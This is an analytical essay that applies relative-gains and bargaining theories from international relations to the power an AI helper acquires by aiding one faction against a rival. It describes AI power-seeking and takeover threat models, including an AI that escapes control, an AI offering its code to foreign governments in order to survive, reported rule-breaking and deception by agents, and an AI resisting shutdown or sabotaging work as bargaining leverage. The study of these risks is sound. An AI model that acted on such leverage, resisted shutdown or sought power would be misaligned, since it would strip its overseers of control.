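# Relative gains and the power an AI acquires by helping one side defeat another

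## Relative gains, absolute gains and the helper as a third party

In international relations theory, a party's absolute gain from an arrangement is how much it gains compared with its own earlier position. Its relative gain is how much it gains compared with another party to the same arrangement. A state whose economy grows by 3 per cent under a trade treaty has gained in absolute terms, but it has lost in relative terms if its treaty partner's economy grows by 6 per cent. In the 1980s and 1990s, political scientists argued over which measure governs states' choices and whether fear of a partner's larger gain keeps states from cooperating.

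Much of that argument starts from two parties dealing with each other. A conflict in which one side accepts outside help has at least three: the faction that accepts the help (a state, a company, a government or a group), the rival it wants to defeat or outpace, and the helper. The faction may beat its rival and still end up weaker relative to the helper than it was before. With AI, the helper may be the AI system or the company that supplies it, and the faction has to ask what either one acquires by helping.

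### Borrowed arms

The worry is much older than AI. Machiavelli gave most of a chapter of *The Prince* (English edition of 1916) to auxiliaries, the troops that another ruler sends to a prince who asks for help. He wrote that such troops may be good in themselves but always harm the prince who calls them in, because "losing, one is undone, and winning, one is their captive." His plainest example is the emperor of Constantinople, who sent ten thousand Turks into Greece against his neighbours. When the war was over, they would not leave.

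Machiavelli thought auxiliaries more dangerous than mercenaries because auxiliaries arrive united and under someone else's orders. A prince hires his mercenaries himself and chooses their captain. They have no common loyalty, so even after a victory they need time before they can hurt him. The prince should therefore fear cowardice in mercenaries but courage in auxiliaries, because the better auxiliaries fight, the worse his position is afterwards.

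The same chapter describes a case in which the harm came more slowly and no helper refused to go home. Charles VII of France had built up an infantry of his own. His son Louis XI abolished it and hired Swiss soldiers. The Swiss only did what the king hired them to do, but the French men-at-arms grew so used to fighting beside them that they could no longer win without the Swiss or stand against them.

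Machiavelli was arguing that princes should raise their own troops, but one of his main examples fits this badly. Pope Julius II borrowed Spanish soldiers to take Ferrara. They lost at Ravenna, but the Swiss then unexpectedly drove out the victors, and the pope ended up captive to no one. Machiavelli attributes this to luck, perhaps rightly, but a handful of chosen cases is not enough to support a rule with "always" in it. He also says little about what a prince would suffer by refusing help, except that a wise prince would rather lose with his own men than win with another's, and a prince facing destruction may disagree with that.

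### Who gains more

Kenneth Waltz set out the modern form of the problem in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). International politics is anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce agreements or protect the weak. Waltz argued that an insecure state that could profit from a deal has to ask which side will profit more, because the other side may use a larger share to harm it. He added that states worry about becoming dependent on others through exchange.

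Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), accepted that states live under anarchy but was less pessimistic about cooperation. He treated states as rational egoists, each of which cares about its own payoff and has no interest in its partner's as such. He argued that such states fail to cooperate mostly because each fears the other will cheat, and that international institutions can reduce this fear by supplying information and making agreements easier to reach. Keohane and Martin (1995), replying to the realist John Mearsheimer, wrote that institutionalists expect cooperation only where states have significant common interests.

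Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, objected that Keohane's school had misread what realists mean by anarchy. Realists worry less that nobody enforces contracts than that nothing guarantees a state's survival. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", whose basic aim is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities" (quoted in Lieshout 1992, *Neo-institutional realism*). Such a state will turn down an arrangement that offers it large absolute gains if it expects its partner to gain more.

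Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is the state's utility from the arrangement, V is its own payoff and W is its partner's payoff. The term in brackets is the gap in the partner's favour. When the state gains more than its partner, this term is negative and the gap adds to U. The coefficient k is the state's sensitivity to gaps, and Grieco held that it is always above zero, even between allies. If k were zero, the formula would reduce to U = V, which describes Keohane's egoist.

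Lieshout applied the formula to an example and found that it lets a state accept deals that Grieco's verbal rule would have it refuse. In the example, a state expects 25 units from a deal and its partner expects 60. Under the verbal rule, the state refuses because the partner gains 35 more. With k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts. For any deal that brings the state some gain, U is positive as long as the partner's gain, W, is smaller than (1 + 1/k) times the state's own gain, V. A state with k = 1 therefore accepts a deal if its partner gains less than twice as much as it does, and a state with k = 0.2 accepts if its partner gains less than six times as much.

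This seems to be the formula's main merit, though Lieshout counts it as a defect. Gains are seldom equal, so under the verbal rule one side or the other would have to refuse almost every deal. Lieshout's replacement, a weighted average of the state's payoff and the difference between the two payoffs, ranks deals in the same order as Grieco's formula when the weight on the state's own payoff is 1/(1 + k).

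Lieshout's other objection is harder to answer. The formula compares a deal with zero, as if refusing it would leave the state's position unchanged. But a state will join an alliance against an enemy that would otherwise destroy it, Lieshout writes, even if it loathes the fact that its ally will gain far more. Machiavelli's maxim also leaves out what happens to a state that refuses.

Lieshout also proposes an explanation for why a state is more or less sensitive to a partner's gains, which Grieco's formula leaves open. He expects sensitivity to be low where one party is much stronger than the other and where they are far apart, geographically or politically. It rises as the difference in power shrinks, because even a small addition to the other's capability then looks like a threat.

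### Two parties and many

The realist argument is strongest when only two parties count. Both camps often made their case with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Miller (2024) sets out a version for students in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. Over three rounds, each loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always defect, so the players would gain from finding a way to trust each other.

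Suppose now that each player cares only about the difference between their payoffs. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both worth 0, while a lone defector comes out 10 ahead. The players no longer share an interest in cooperating, and playing more rounds does not restore it. The Open University's free online course *China and the USA* makes the general point that the pursuit of relative gains turns every interaction into a zero-sum one.

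Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted this for two actors but denied that it generalises. He found that a concern for relative gains matters much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and that its effect fades further with more than two competitors. Suppose states A and B consider a deal that would give A 10 and B 20. If there are no other states, A falls 10 behind. If eight other states are outside the deal, A still falls 10 behind B but moves 10 ahead of each of the eight. If A refused out of fear of B, it would give up its gain on all the others, and B might sign with one of them instead.

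Grieco did not accept this result. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), an exchange in the *American Political Science Review*, he argued that Snidal's assumptions let Snidal avoid the realist case when he should have confronted it. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of the number of states does not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. Robert Powell's model ties concern about relative gains to the possible use of force. Grieco called it constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to gaps in gains. Powell defended the value of trying out different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them.

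Snidal seems to have the stronger mathematical argument, but his proof cannot establish how many competitors a given state really has. The world has nearly two hundred states, but a state may have only one neighbour able to destroy it. Snidal also accepted that relative gains may shape cooperation where a few states matter most.

Miller thinks the whole debate was misguided. Following Powell, he argues that the two camps were comparing assumptions about preferences, which no evidence could decide between, and that a theory ought to explain a state's concern for relative gains as an effect of its security environment. This criticism applies to Grieco's k, which measures how much a state minds a gap but doesn't explain why. Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, added that the literature had neglected domestic politics. Internal politics matters for a faction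 too, since the ministry or the managers who approve the help may profit from it even when the state or the company as a whole does not.

Snidal's result gives a faction reasons both for and against accepting a helper. A third party makes the deal easier to accept, because the faction can make up against its rival what it loses to the helper. In the example with ten states, however, the eight outsiders remain after A and B sign, whereas help against a rival is meant to remove a competitor. If it succeeds, a contest among three becomes close to a contest between two, where Snidal agrees that relative gains do most to block cooperation.

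### What the helper gains

A helper usually gains access, infrastructure, information and the faction's dependence, rather than a payment that one could simply enter as W. Access covers the systems, places and decisions that the helper may enter or act on. The Turks in Greece, for example, had access because they were physically present and armed. Infrastructure is the physical and organisational means that others build for the helper or that the helper runs, such as bases, data centres and factories. The information concerns the faction, the rival and the conflict. Dependence is what the faction would lose if the help stopped, after allowing for substitutes.

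These four channels differ in how easily a faction can close them after winning the war. It can withdraw access, at least formally. It can seize infrastructure if it has people who know how to run it. It cannot take back information, and it can reduce dependence only by building or buying a replacement, which takes time.

Any of the four channels can give the helper leverage, meaning the ability to change another party's behaviour by withholding something it needs or by harming it, but a helper whom the faction can easily replace has little leverage. A king who can hire other soldiers of the same quality next month depends on soldiers, but hardly at all on the Swiss. Lieshout recalls that Adam Smith, despite his faith in the division of labour, wanted to exempt industries necessary for defence from free trade with foreign nations. Smith was in effect willing to pay more for a substitute at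 home.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how dependence on AI could grow without anyone intending it. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind firms that allow it. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, others need still more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Switching the systems off becomes harder until it is impractical. A military without AI would also be outmatched, so governments keep using it, and AI gains authority without seizing anything. This is a forecast, and the paper gives little attention to the possibility that firms keep several suppliers or maintain manual skills on purpose. The mechanism is very close to the one in the story of Louis XI and his infantry.

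### The AI system and the company that supplies it

When the help comes from an AI, "helper" can refer to the system or to the company that supplies it, and the two gain different things. The company gains fees, contracts, data about the customer, and perhaps a say in policy. Its managers can bargain, and laws and shareholders constrain them. The system, if it gains anything, gains permissions on a network, a part in decisions, and more copies of itself running on more machines.

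Permission given to a model may add to the model's own power or to that of the company that supplies it. Suppose a ministry lets a model read its intelligence traffic. If the model does only what the ministry asks or what the company's staff direct, then the company holds any lasting advantage, and "the power of the AI" is shorthand for the company's power. If the model pursues some aim that neither of them gave it, the access serves that aim, and the company may be as exposed as the ministry. Telling these cases apart requires asking who could use the gain in a dispute, and against whose wishes.

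An AI system partly resembles each of Machiavelli's two kinds of soldier, mercenaries and auxiliaries. A customer pays for it as a prince pays mercenaries. But the copies of a single model share the same training and may take their updates from a company that the customer does not control, so they also resemble auxiliaries, who "are all united".

Treating the AI system itself as a party assumes that it behaves consistently enough across situations to count as pursuing goals, that it can keep what it gains from one task to the next, that its copies act to some common effect, and that it can act against the people who run it. The system need not be conscious. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call it a common misconception that it must be, since developers train AI systems to carry out complex strategies whether or not the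 systems experience anything. It need not be hostile either, because an AI could harm people as a by-product, for instance by using up resources they need.

Rendall and colleagues note that the reasons for expecting advanced AI to seek power resemble arguments in neorealism, the school that Waltz founded. Power, resources and survival help with almost any goal. Governments will want AIs that extend their influence, and systems that do not accumulate power are likely to lose ground to systems that do. The parallel suggests what to investigate, but it is not evidence that AI will seek power. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it is hard to be very sure either that power-seeking by misaligned AI gravely threatens human survival or that it poses no such threat at all.

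The evidence they can cite from existing systems is narrower. Some AIs knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, some deceive, and frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested. One source for the rule-breaking is an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This evidence supports the assumption that a system can act against its operators' rules, but it is less relevant to the assumption that a system keeps its gains afterwards.

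Rendall and colleagues also borrow a scenario from Lukas Gloor (2016) in which the AI itself offers to help. An AI that wants to survive could send its code to foreign governments, "ideally ones who have little to lose and a lot to gain", and promise to help them achieve world domination. In Machiavelli's terms, the auxiliaries would offer themselves to the prince least able to refuse them.

### A worked example

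The figures in this example are invented for illustration. They represent each party's capability before and after an AI helps the faction against its rival. The example treats the AI as a party in its own right, but the arithmetic would be the same if the helper were a company.

| Party | Before help | After help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction | 45 | 60 | +15 |
| Rival | 50 | 20 | −30 |
| AI | 5 | 40 | +35 |

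The faction starts slightly behind its rival and ends with three times the rival's capability. Meanwhile, it goes from having nine times the AI's capability to having one and a half times.

Suppose the faction applies Grieco's formula to the AI alone, with k = 1. Its own gain V is 15 and the AI's gain W is 35, so the score is 15 − 1 × (35 − 15) = −5, and the faction refuses the AI's help. Now suppose the faction also cares about its standing against the rival, with a much smaller k of 0.2. The rival's change is −30, which adds a term of −0.2 × (−30 − 15) = +9. The total is then −5 + 9 = 4, and the faction accepts.

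In both calculations the AI gains 35 and the faction minds that gain equally. Fear of the rival makes the faction tolerate the AI's gain. A little fear is enough, because any k towards the rival above one ninth moves the score from refusal to acceptance.

The faction may also accept the AI's help without considering the rival's losses. If its k towards the AI is below 0.75, the first score is already positive. If Lieshout is right that sensitivity is low where the difference in power is large, we should expect a low k at the outset, because an AI with 5 hardly looks like a competitor to a faction with 45. The AI does look like a competitor at 60 to 40, but by then the faction has already accepted its help.

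His point about the status quo changes the calculation again. Suppose that refusing help means losing to the rival, so that the faction falls to 30 while the AI stays at 5. The faction's payoff from refusing is then −15 and the AI's is 0, so refusal scores −15 − 1 × (0 + 15) = −30 even with no weight on the rival, whereas accepting scored −5. A faction in that position understands the consequences when it accepts the help, and its choice is hard to call a mistake.

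The formula also ignores levels of power, so it would give the same −5 if the AI had begun at 40 and risen to 75, well past the faction. It ignores dependence too. If 25 of the faction's 60 would disappear when the help stopped, the faction on its own has 35, less than the 45 it began with and less than the AI's 40. Machiavelli described the French in roughly this position. The faction could ask the AI in advance to promise restraint, but a party whose power is growing has trouble making such a promise believable (the commitment problem).

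### The AI as a possible winner

Two recent works on international politics reason in this way about AI, but they give different weight to the rival and the helper. Like Waltz, Hendrycks and colleagues start from the premise that states in a system with no central authority rely on their own strength, and so "seek to preserve their relative power". AI could upset the balance through the economy, since agents that do the work of skilled staff would make a country's stock of AI chips a measure of its strength. It could also give one state what they call a strategic monopoly, which would let it decide the fate of its rivals. They expect rivals to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to this, and they want governments to turn that threat into a stable system of deterrence.

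Hendrycks and colleagues do consider the AI, and say outright that the final victory might go to the AIs. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might similarly tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million. In the terms of the worked example, the officials have a high k towards the rival and hardly any towards the AI. But the deterrence scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues propose acts on a rival's bid for dominance, and it is difficult to see how threats of sabotage from abroad would slow the growth of everyday dependence on AI that they describe inside each country.

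Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give the AI a larger role. They argue that a race to superintelligence carries three dangers for the United States: it could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of the superintelligence. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy among states with a hierarchy under itself. A superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch", and they call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete". Grieco's formula could cover this possibility with a term for the AI alongside the one for the rival.

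The main counterargument is that a faction should win first and deal with the helper afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead over China would leave time to work on making AI safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would not attack first, Washington would use the lead for safety, and an American monopoly would not produce a dictator at home. The worked example raises another doubt, because a faction that waits until it has won faces a much stronger helper than the one it could have refused.

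They recommend that states share what they learn about controlling AI, as the United States told the Soviet Union what it knew about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state concerned with relative gains has unusually little reason to withhold this knowledge, since no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing it can still strengthen a rival, because an AI that reliably does what its operators want is also a more useful weapon.

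Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the rival is as threatening as Americans tend to assume. China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that actors associated with the United States have built and promoted the story of such a race almost entirely on their own, and they add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Some of the lobbyists probably believe what they say. But if a small rise in fear of the rival is enough to make a faction accept help, the companies that sell the help have a reason to encourage that fear.

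## When a partner's gains become a threat: force, bargaining and promises

Grieco's formula takes states' concern for relative gains as given. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced that concern to the constraints states face. A state that cares only about its own payoff may still worry about a partner's gain if the partner could later use that gain to attack it. The worry should then grow or shrink with the usefulness of force.

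Economists reason about firms in this way, as Miller points out in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*. They assume that a monopolist and a firm in a crowded market both want profit, and they explain the difference in their behavior by the market each one faces.

### From a gap in gains to a threat

Two states and two rounds are enough to illustrate the logic. In this invented example, A and B are equally strong and split a prize equally. In the first round they decide whether to sign a deal that benefits both but benefits B more, raising B's chance of winning a war from 50 to 60 per cent. In the second round either state may attack, and the winner takes the whole prize. Each state cares only about what it ends up with.

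Before signing, A has to work out what B would do in the second round. If B would lose the equivalent of 20 per cent of the prize by fighting, an attack is worth 60 − 20 = 40 per cent to B. That is less than the half it already holds, so B has no reason to attack, and A can sign and ignore the gap. If B would lose only 5 per cent, an attack is worth 55 per cent. A would then have to concede at least 5 points of the prize to keep the peace, and it should sign only if the deal is worth more than that. A's preferences are the same in both cases, but the gap matters to A only if B's loss from fighting would be below 10 per cent.

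A state can therefore look like Keohane's egoist when using force would bring it heavy losses, and like Grieco's positionalist when those losses would be light. Powell presented many of the differences between the two schools as special cases of one model. An essay published by E-IR makes the same distinction and adds that economic integration is increasing these losses worldwide. That may be true of two economies that depend on each other about equally, but integration can also leave one side much more dependent than the other.

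Powell (1996) later tied the risk of war to the gap between the existing division of benefits and the distribution of power. In the example, B becomes dangerous because it holds half the prize but is strong enough to win more by fighting. A partner that grows stronger is less of a threat if its share already matches its strength.

The second round also undermines the usual hope that repeated dealings will keep partners honest. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same players return each time with the same options, so each can punish the other for cheating. Miller notes that if one player can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

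Grieco's objection that the model omits other sources of concern about relative gains still has some merit. A supplier, for example, can hurt a customer without using force by withholding a service. Powell defended the use of different assumptions, and both he and Snidal described their work as building on elements of realism and neoliberalism, but neither point adds the missing sources to the model.

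Part of the objection disappears if "force" covers more than armies. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, applied similar reasoning to coups and civil wars, in which a party accepts losses to secure a share of what is in dispute. A helper's threat to cut off the faction fits this description, since both usually lose something if the helper carries it out. But the model still doesn't cover a state that values being ahead for its own sake.

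### The range of possible settlements

Fighting is costly, which makes it hard to explain why anyone fights. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would both prefer to a war.

In the notation of Powell's 2006 article, p is one side's chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to that side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other. These amounts are their disagreement points, or what each would have if bargaining failed. If p is 60 per cent and d is 20 per cent, the first side expects 48 per cent of the prize from a war and the other expects 32 per cent. Any split that gives the first side between 48 and 68 per cent leaves both at least as well off as fighting would. These splits form the bargaining range, and its width always equals the fraction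 that war would destroy, here 20 percentage points.

A party can therefore improve its terms without fighting, by raising what it would get if talks failed. A faction's helper may be able to ask for more each year even if it never threatens anyone.

Fearon described three reasons why states might fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to war. They may have private information about their strength and a motive to misrepresent it. What they are disputing may be impossible to divide. Or they may be unable to commit themselves to keeping the bargain.

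Powell doubted that private information explains as much about war as scholars had assumed. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting both sides usually know each other's abilities well. He also pointed to 1939, when Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims as war approached, and that certainty made an agreement less likely. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

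Powell argued that the problem with indivisible prizes is also one of commitment. Two states that cannot divide a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would. Both would do better than by fighting, since the lottery destroys nothing. Arbitration similarly saves the two sides in a contract dispute the cost of going to court, but it works only if the loser has to accept the ruling. No court can make the state that loses the lottery hand over the territory.

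### Why a growing party cannot promise restraint

The commitment problem is most serious when power is shifting. Suppose one party is weak now but will soon be strong, and its opponent could still win a good share by fighting today. The rising party would rather make concessions than fight. It can offer everything being divided in the current round and promise generous shares in later rounds, but it cannot credibly promise to keep less in those rounds than it could then win by force. If the current offer and the credible part of the promise are together worth less to the declining party than fighting now, it fights.

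The promise may be sincere, but both parties know in advance that keeping it will later be against the growing party's interest.

In Powell's version of the model, if the growing party's chance of winning will rise by Δ and both parties care enough about the future, the declining party prefers to fight at once when

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the declining party would lose by waiting, and the right side is what war would destroy. If war destroys 20 per cent of the prize, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no shift short of 100 points is enough. The danger comes from shifts that are both large and rapid, since small or slow ones may leave room for a deal at every step.

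The same reasoning applies when striking first gives an advantage. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f and being attacked first lowers it by f, no split satisfies both sides when 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the stakes that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys 20 per cent, an f of more than 12.5 percentage points is enough. A helper that already works inside the faction's systems could plausibly have such an advantage, and so could a faction that controls the helper's power supply.

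Leaders can also block a settlement that would suit their own country, as Powell's article models. Suppose a government has an even chance of staying in office if it settles with a foreign rival, but is sure to stay if it fights and wins. Suppose too that its country has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and that whoever governs must leave 10 per cent of national resources to the opposition. By Powell's formula, a settlement can satisfy both the government and the rival only if war would destroy about a third of the prize or more. Such a government has a private reason to prefer help in winning, even if a deal would be better for the country.

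Staying at peace also has costs. Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) models states that must keep dividing their resources between arms and the things they want. His later article quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) similarly finds that states can limit their military competition only as far as the danger of attack allows. A faction with a powerful helper would have a comparable expense, because it would permanently need auditors, spare systems and staff who could take the work back. The faction should weigh that expense against the benefit of the help from the start.

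### Bargaining over the sources of power

In the cases discussed so far, power shifted for reasons outside the bargain, such as faster economic growth. A helper's power often grows because of the bargain itself. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied this problem using territory, which is valuable in itself and also provides the means to take more territory. He suggested that market shares and electoral rules work in a similar way. Access and infrastructure do too, because a contract that lets a helper run a data centre changes what the helper can ask for when the contract comes up for renewal.

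In Fearon's game, one state proposes a division of the territory in each round, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round. Fearon found that the states never fight, even though each concession leads to another, provided that small changes in territory cause only small changes in the odds of winning. In each round, the proposing state asks for just enough to leave the other indifferent between giving way and fighting.

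His simplest rule makes a state's chance of winning equal to its share of the territory. The proposer then gains c(1 − δ)² of the territory in every round, where c is the other state's cost of fighting and δ is the weight both states give to the next round relative to this one. Suppose c equals one round's benefit from the whole territory and δ is 0.9. The proposer then gains 1 per cent of the territory per round, so if it starts with half, it has all of it after 50 rounds. If territory had no effect on power, the same proposer would gain 10 per cent of the territory immediately and nothing afterwards.

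The weaker state gives up much less at a time because it understands what a concession will lead to, but no single concession is worth a war. This result depends heavily on who makes the offers. Under the same rule, the concessions would go the other way if the other state made the offers. A faction that drafts the terms at each renewal is therefore better placed than one that receives a standard contract from its supplier.

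The outcome also depends on how much each gain adds to a side's power. When a small gain near an even balance greatly improves a side's odds of winning, the side that starts ahead eventually takes everything or nearly everything. The two sides tend to settle near an even split when gains change the odds only slightly. Fearon linked these cases to the older idea that some military technologies favour attack and others defence.

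War becomes possible when a small concession produces a sudden jump in power. Fearon's examples are a river crossing, a mountain range and the Golan Heights. The state that wants the concession cannot bind itself not to use the advantage it would gain, so the other state may fight to keep a strip of land that is worth little in itself. In Fearon's version, even a small jump can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell found this less convincing, because Fearon's way of counting the losses from war makes them almost negligible for very patient states. If war always destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause a war, or about 18 percentage points when d is 15 per cent.

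Some kinds of access probably resemble the mountain pass. Giving a helper administrator rights over the backups, for example, could decide who wins a later dispute. Letting it read one more database may change little, though a contract might list both as ordinary technical permissions.

### The worked example as a contest

In the worked example, the AI's help against the rival raised the faction's capability from 45 to 60 and the AI's own from 5 to 40, while the rival's fell from 50 to 20. If we use Fearon's simplest rule and take a party's chance of winning as its share of the two sides' combined capability, the faction's chance against the rival rises from 45/95 (47 per cent) to 60/80 (75 per cent). Its chance against the AI falls from 45/50 (90 per cent) to 60/100 (60 per cent).

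Now suppose that the faction and the AI disagree over how to divide a prize, and that fighting would do the AI harm equal to 15 per cent of the prize's value. Fighting could mean resisting shutdown or sabotaging work or, if the helper is a company, cutting off service. The smallest share the AI would accept is its chance of winning minus this harm. Before the help, this is 10 − 15, which is below zero, so the AI would settle for no share. Afterwards, it is 40 − 15 = 25 per cent.

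The four channels through which a helper gains affect different parts of this sum.

| Situation | AI's capability | Faction's capability | AI's chance | AI's cost | Least the AI would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the help | 5 | 45 | 10% | 15% | nothing |
| After the help | 40 | 60 | 40% | 15% | 25% |
| After, and the AI withdraws its help | 40 | 40 | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| After, and access makes fighting cheaper | 40 | 60 | 40% | 5% | 35% |
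| After, and the faction shuts down some infrastructure | 20 | 60 | 25% | 15% | 10% |

Infrastructure raises the AI's capability. If the AI had grown to 40 while the faction stayed at 45, the AI would have demanded at least 32 per cent, so the faction's gain from the help lowers that minimum by about 7 points. Dependence lowers the faction's capability when bargaining fails. If 20 of its 60 disappear with the help, the two sides are level and the AI's minimum rises to 35 per cent. Access can also raise the minimum to 35 per cent, because a helper already inside the systems it would need to disrupt might lose 5 per cent in a fight instead of 15.

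Information has no row in the table because it mainly affects where in the range the two sides settle. If the faction would also lose 15 per cent by fighting, it would concede up to 55 per cent to avoid a fight, so the range after the help runs from 25 to 55 per cent. A helper that has read the faction's internal papers may know how much the faction would concede.

The AI's gains matter less as its cost of fighting rises. At a cost of 10 per cent or below, the help adds 30 points to the AI's minimum. Above 10 per cent the increase shrinks, and at 40 per cent it disappears, because even the stronger AI would settle for nothing rather than fight. If the faction depends on the help, as in the third row, the increase disappears only when the cost reaches 50 per cent.

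This cut-off comes partly from treating the loss from fighting as a fixed amount that the AI bears whether it wins or loses. If a fight destroys 15 per cent of the prize, as in Powell's 2006 model, the AI's disagreement point rises from 8.5 to 34 per cent as the AI grows stronger, and only total destruction would bring it down to zero. A more destructive fight still lowers the disagreement point, but a faction cannot count on reaching a level of destruction at which the AI's growth no longer matters.

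### Whether the help pays

The percentages below show what the faction can expect to keep if it must first win the prize from the rival and then divide it with the AI. Each is the faction's chance of beating the rival multiplied by the share it would keep afterwards. They leave out losses from fighting the rival, which we assume are the same in every case.

| Choice | AI settles for its minimum | AI gets the most the faction would concede |
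|---|---|---|
| Refuse the help | 47% | 36% |
| Accept, and remain able to do without it | 56% | 34% |
| Accept, and become dependent on it | 49% | 26% |

Help is clearly worthwhile only when the faction bargains well and can manage without the helper. A dependent faction gains almost nothing in the good case and loses heavily in the bad one, even though the help raises its chance of beating the rival by 28 percentage points in both. The comparison would change if refusing help meant near-certain defeat.

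Fearon's result about settlements implies that the faction could also make a deal with the rival. Whatever the faction expects to concede to the AI later makes winning with the AI's help worth less, so the faction should prefer a wider range of settlements to a fight with the rival.

The AI's chance against the faction rises by 30 points, so by Powell's condition a patient faction would prefer to fight the AI before it grows if fighting destroyed less than about 23 per cent of the prize. Refusing the help would usually lose the faction less than fighting would. But if the same growth came in ten steps of 3 points each, the faction would prefer to fight at any one step only if fighting destroyed less than about 3 per cent. It might then reasonably let every step pass and still end up at 60 to 40.

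### What the calculation assumes

All of this assumes that the AI and the faction have separate goals. If the AI wants only what the faction wants, they have nothing to divide, and the AI's rise from 5 to 40 adds to the faction's strength. We cannot tell from the numbers whether the AI's goals are separate.

The calculation also assumes that capability can be measured on a single scale and that a party's share of it predicts who would win. Armies are already hard to compare this way, and it is much less clear how to add up a model's copies, permissions and knowledge of a customer. The calculation further assumes that both sides know exactly the odds of winning and the losses from fighting, and that each contest has only two sides. In practice, the AI might also bargain with the defeated rival, or several factions might combine against the AI.

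The assumption most open to change is that the faction cannot take back what the AI has gained. Parties can bargain over the growth of power itself, and a limit on capability is more reliable than a promise of restraint because it doesn't depend on the stronger party's later goodwill. In the table, shutting down infrastructure worth 20 to the AI cuts its minimum demand from 25 to 10 per cent. A faction could seek a similar effect with permissions that expire, data centres that its own staff can run, or a second supplier. These limits may make the AI's help less effective against the rival, and they are easiest to impose while the AI still has only 5.

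## Models of bargaining between humans and AI

Fearon and Powell had states and armed groups in mind. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies their reasoning to a conflict between humanity and AI. He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are about as powerful as humans. He leaves out much stronger systems because he thinks bargaining models don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills.

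### Uncertain odds and sudden jumps

The two sides have a bargaining range only if they roughly agree on who would win. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, and that humans and the AI each put their own chance of winning at 60 per cent. Each side then expects 48 per cent of the prize from fighting, or 96 per cent in total, which leaves a little room for a deal. If the humans put their chance at 80 per cent instead, they expect 64 per cent. The total rises to 112 per cent of the prize, so no division satisfies both sides.

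Goldstein thinks disagreements about the odds of winning a war are especially likely between humans and AI. There is no obvious way to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and biological weapons may have no effect on software. Developers also have little insight into how a model will pursue its goals. Both sides could in principle share this uncertainty and still agree on the odds, but Goldstein gives three reasons to expect otherwise: AIs may analyse evidence differently from people, each side has a motive to bluff, and many people may assume that an AI can never be more than a docile servant.

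He also expects AI's power to grow in jumps. Fearon found that rivals can keep making deals while power shifts gradually, but language models have sometimes gone abruptly from failing a task to performing it. AI systems that improve other AI systems could make growth even faster. Jumps would give humans a reason to attack before the next one, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. This argument is in some tension with his point about measurement, because if test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, a jump in scores is weak evidence of a jump in AI's odds of winning.

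Some of the most likely subjects of negotiation would themselves shift the balance of power. If an AI accepts an off-switch, it becomes weaker in every later dispute, and if humans let it improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger.

A war between humans and AIs would also be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at a border or spare each other's cities because each has something similar to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

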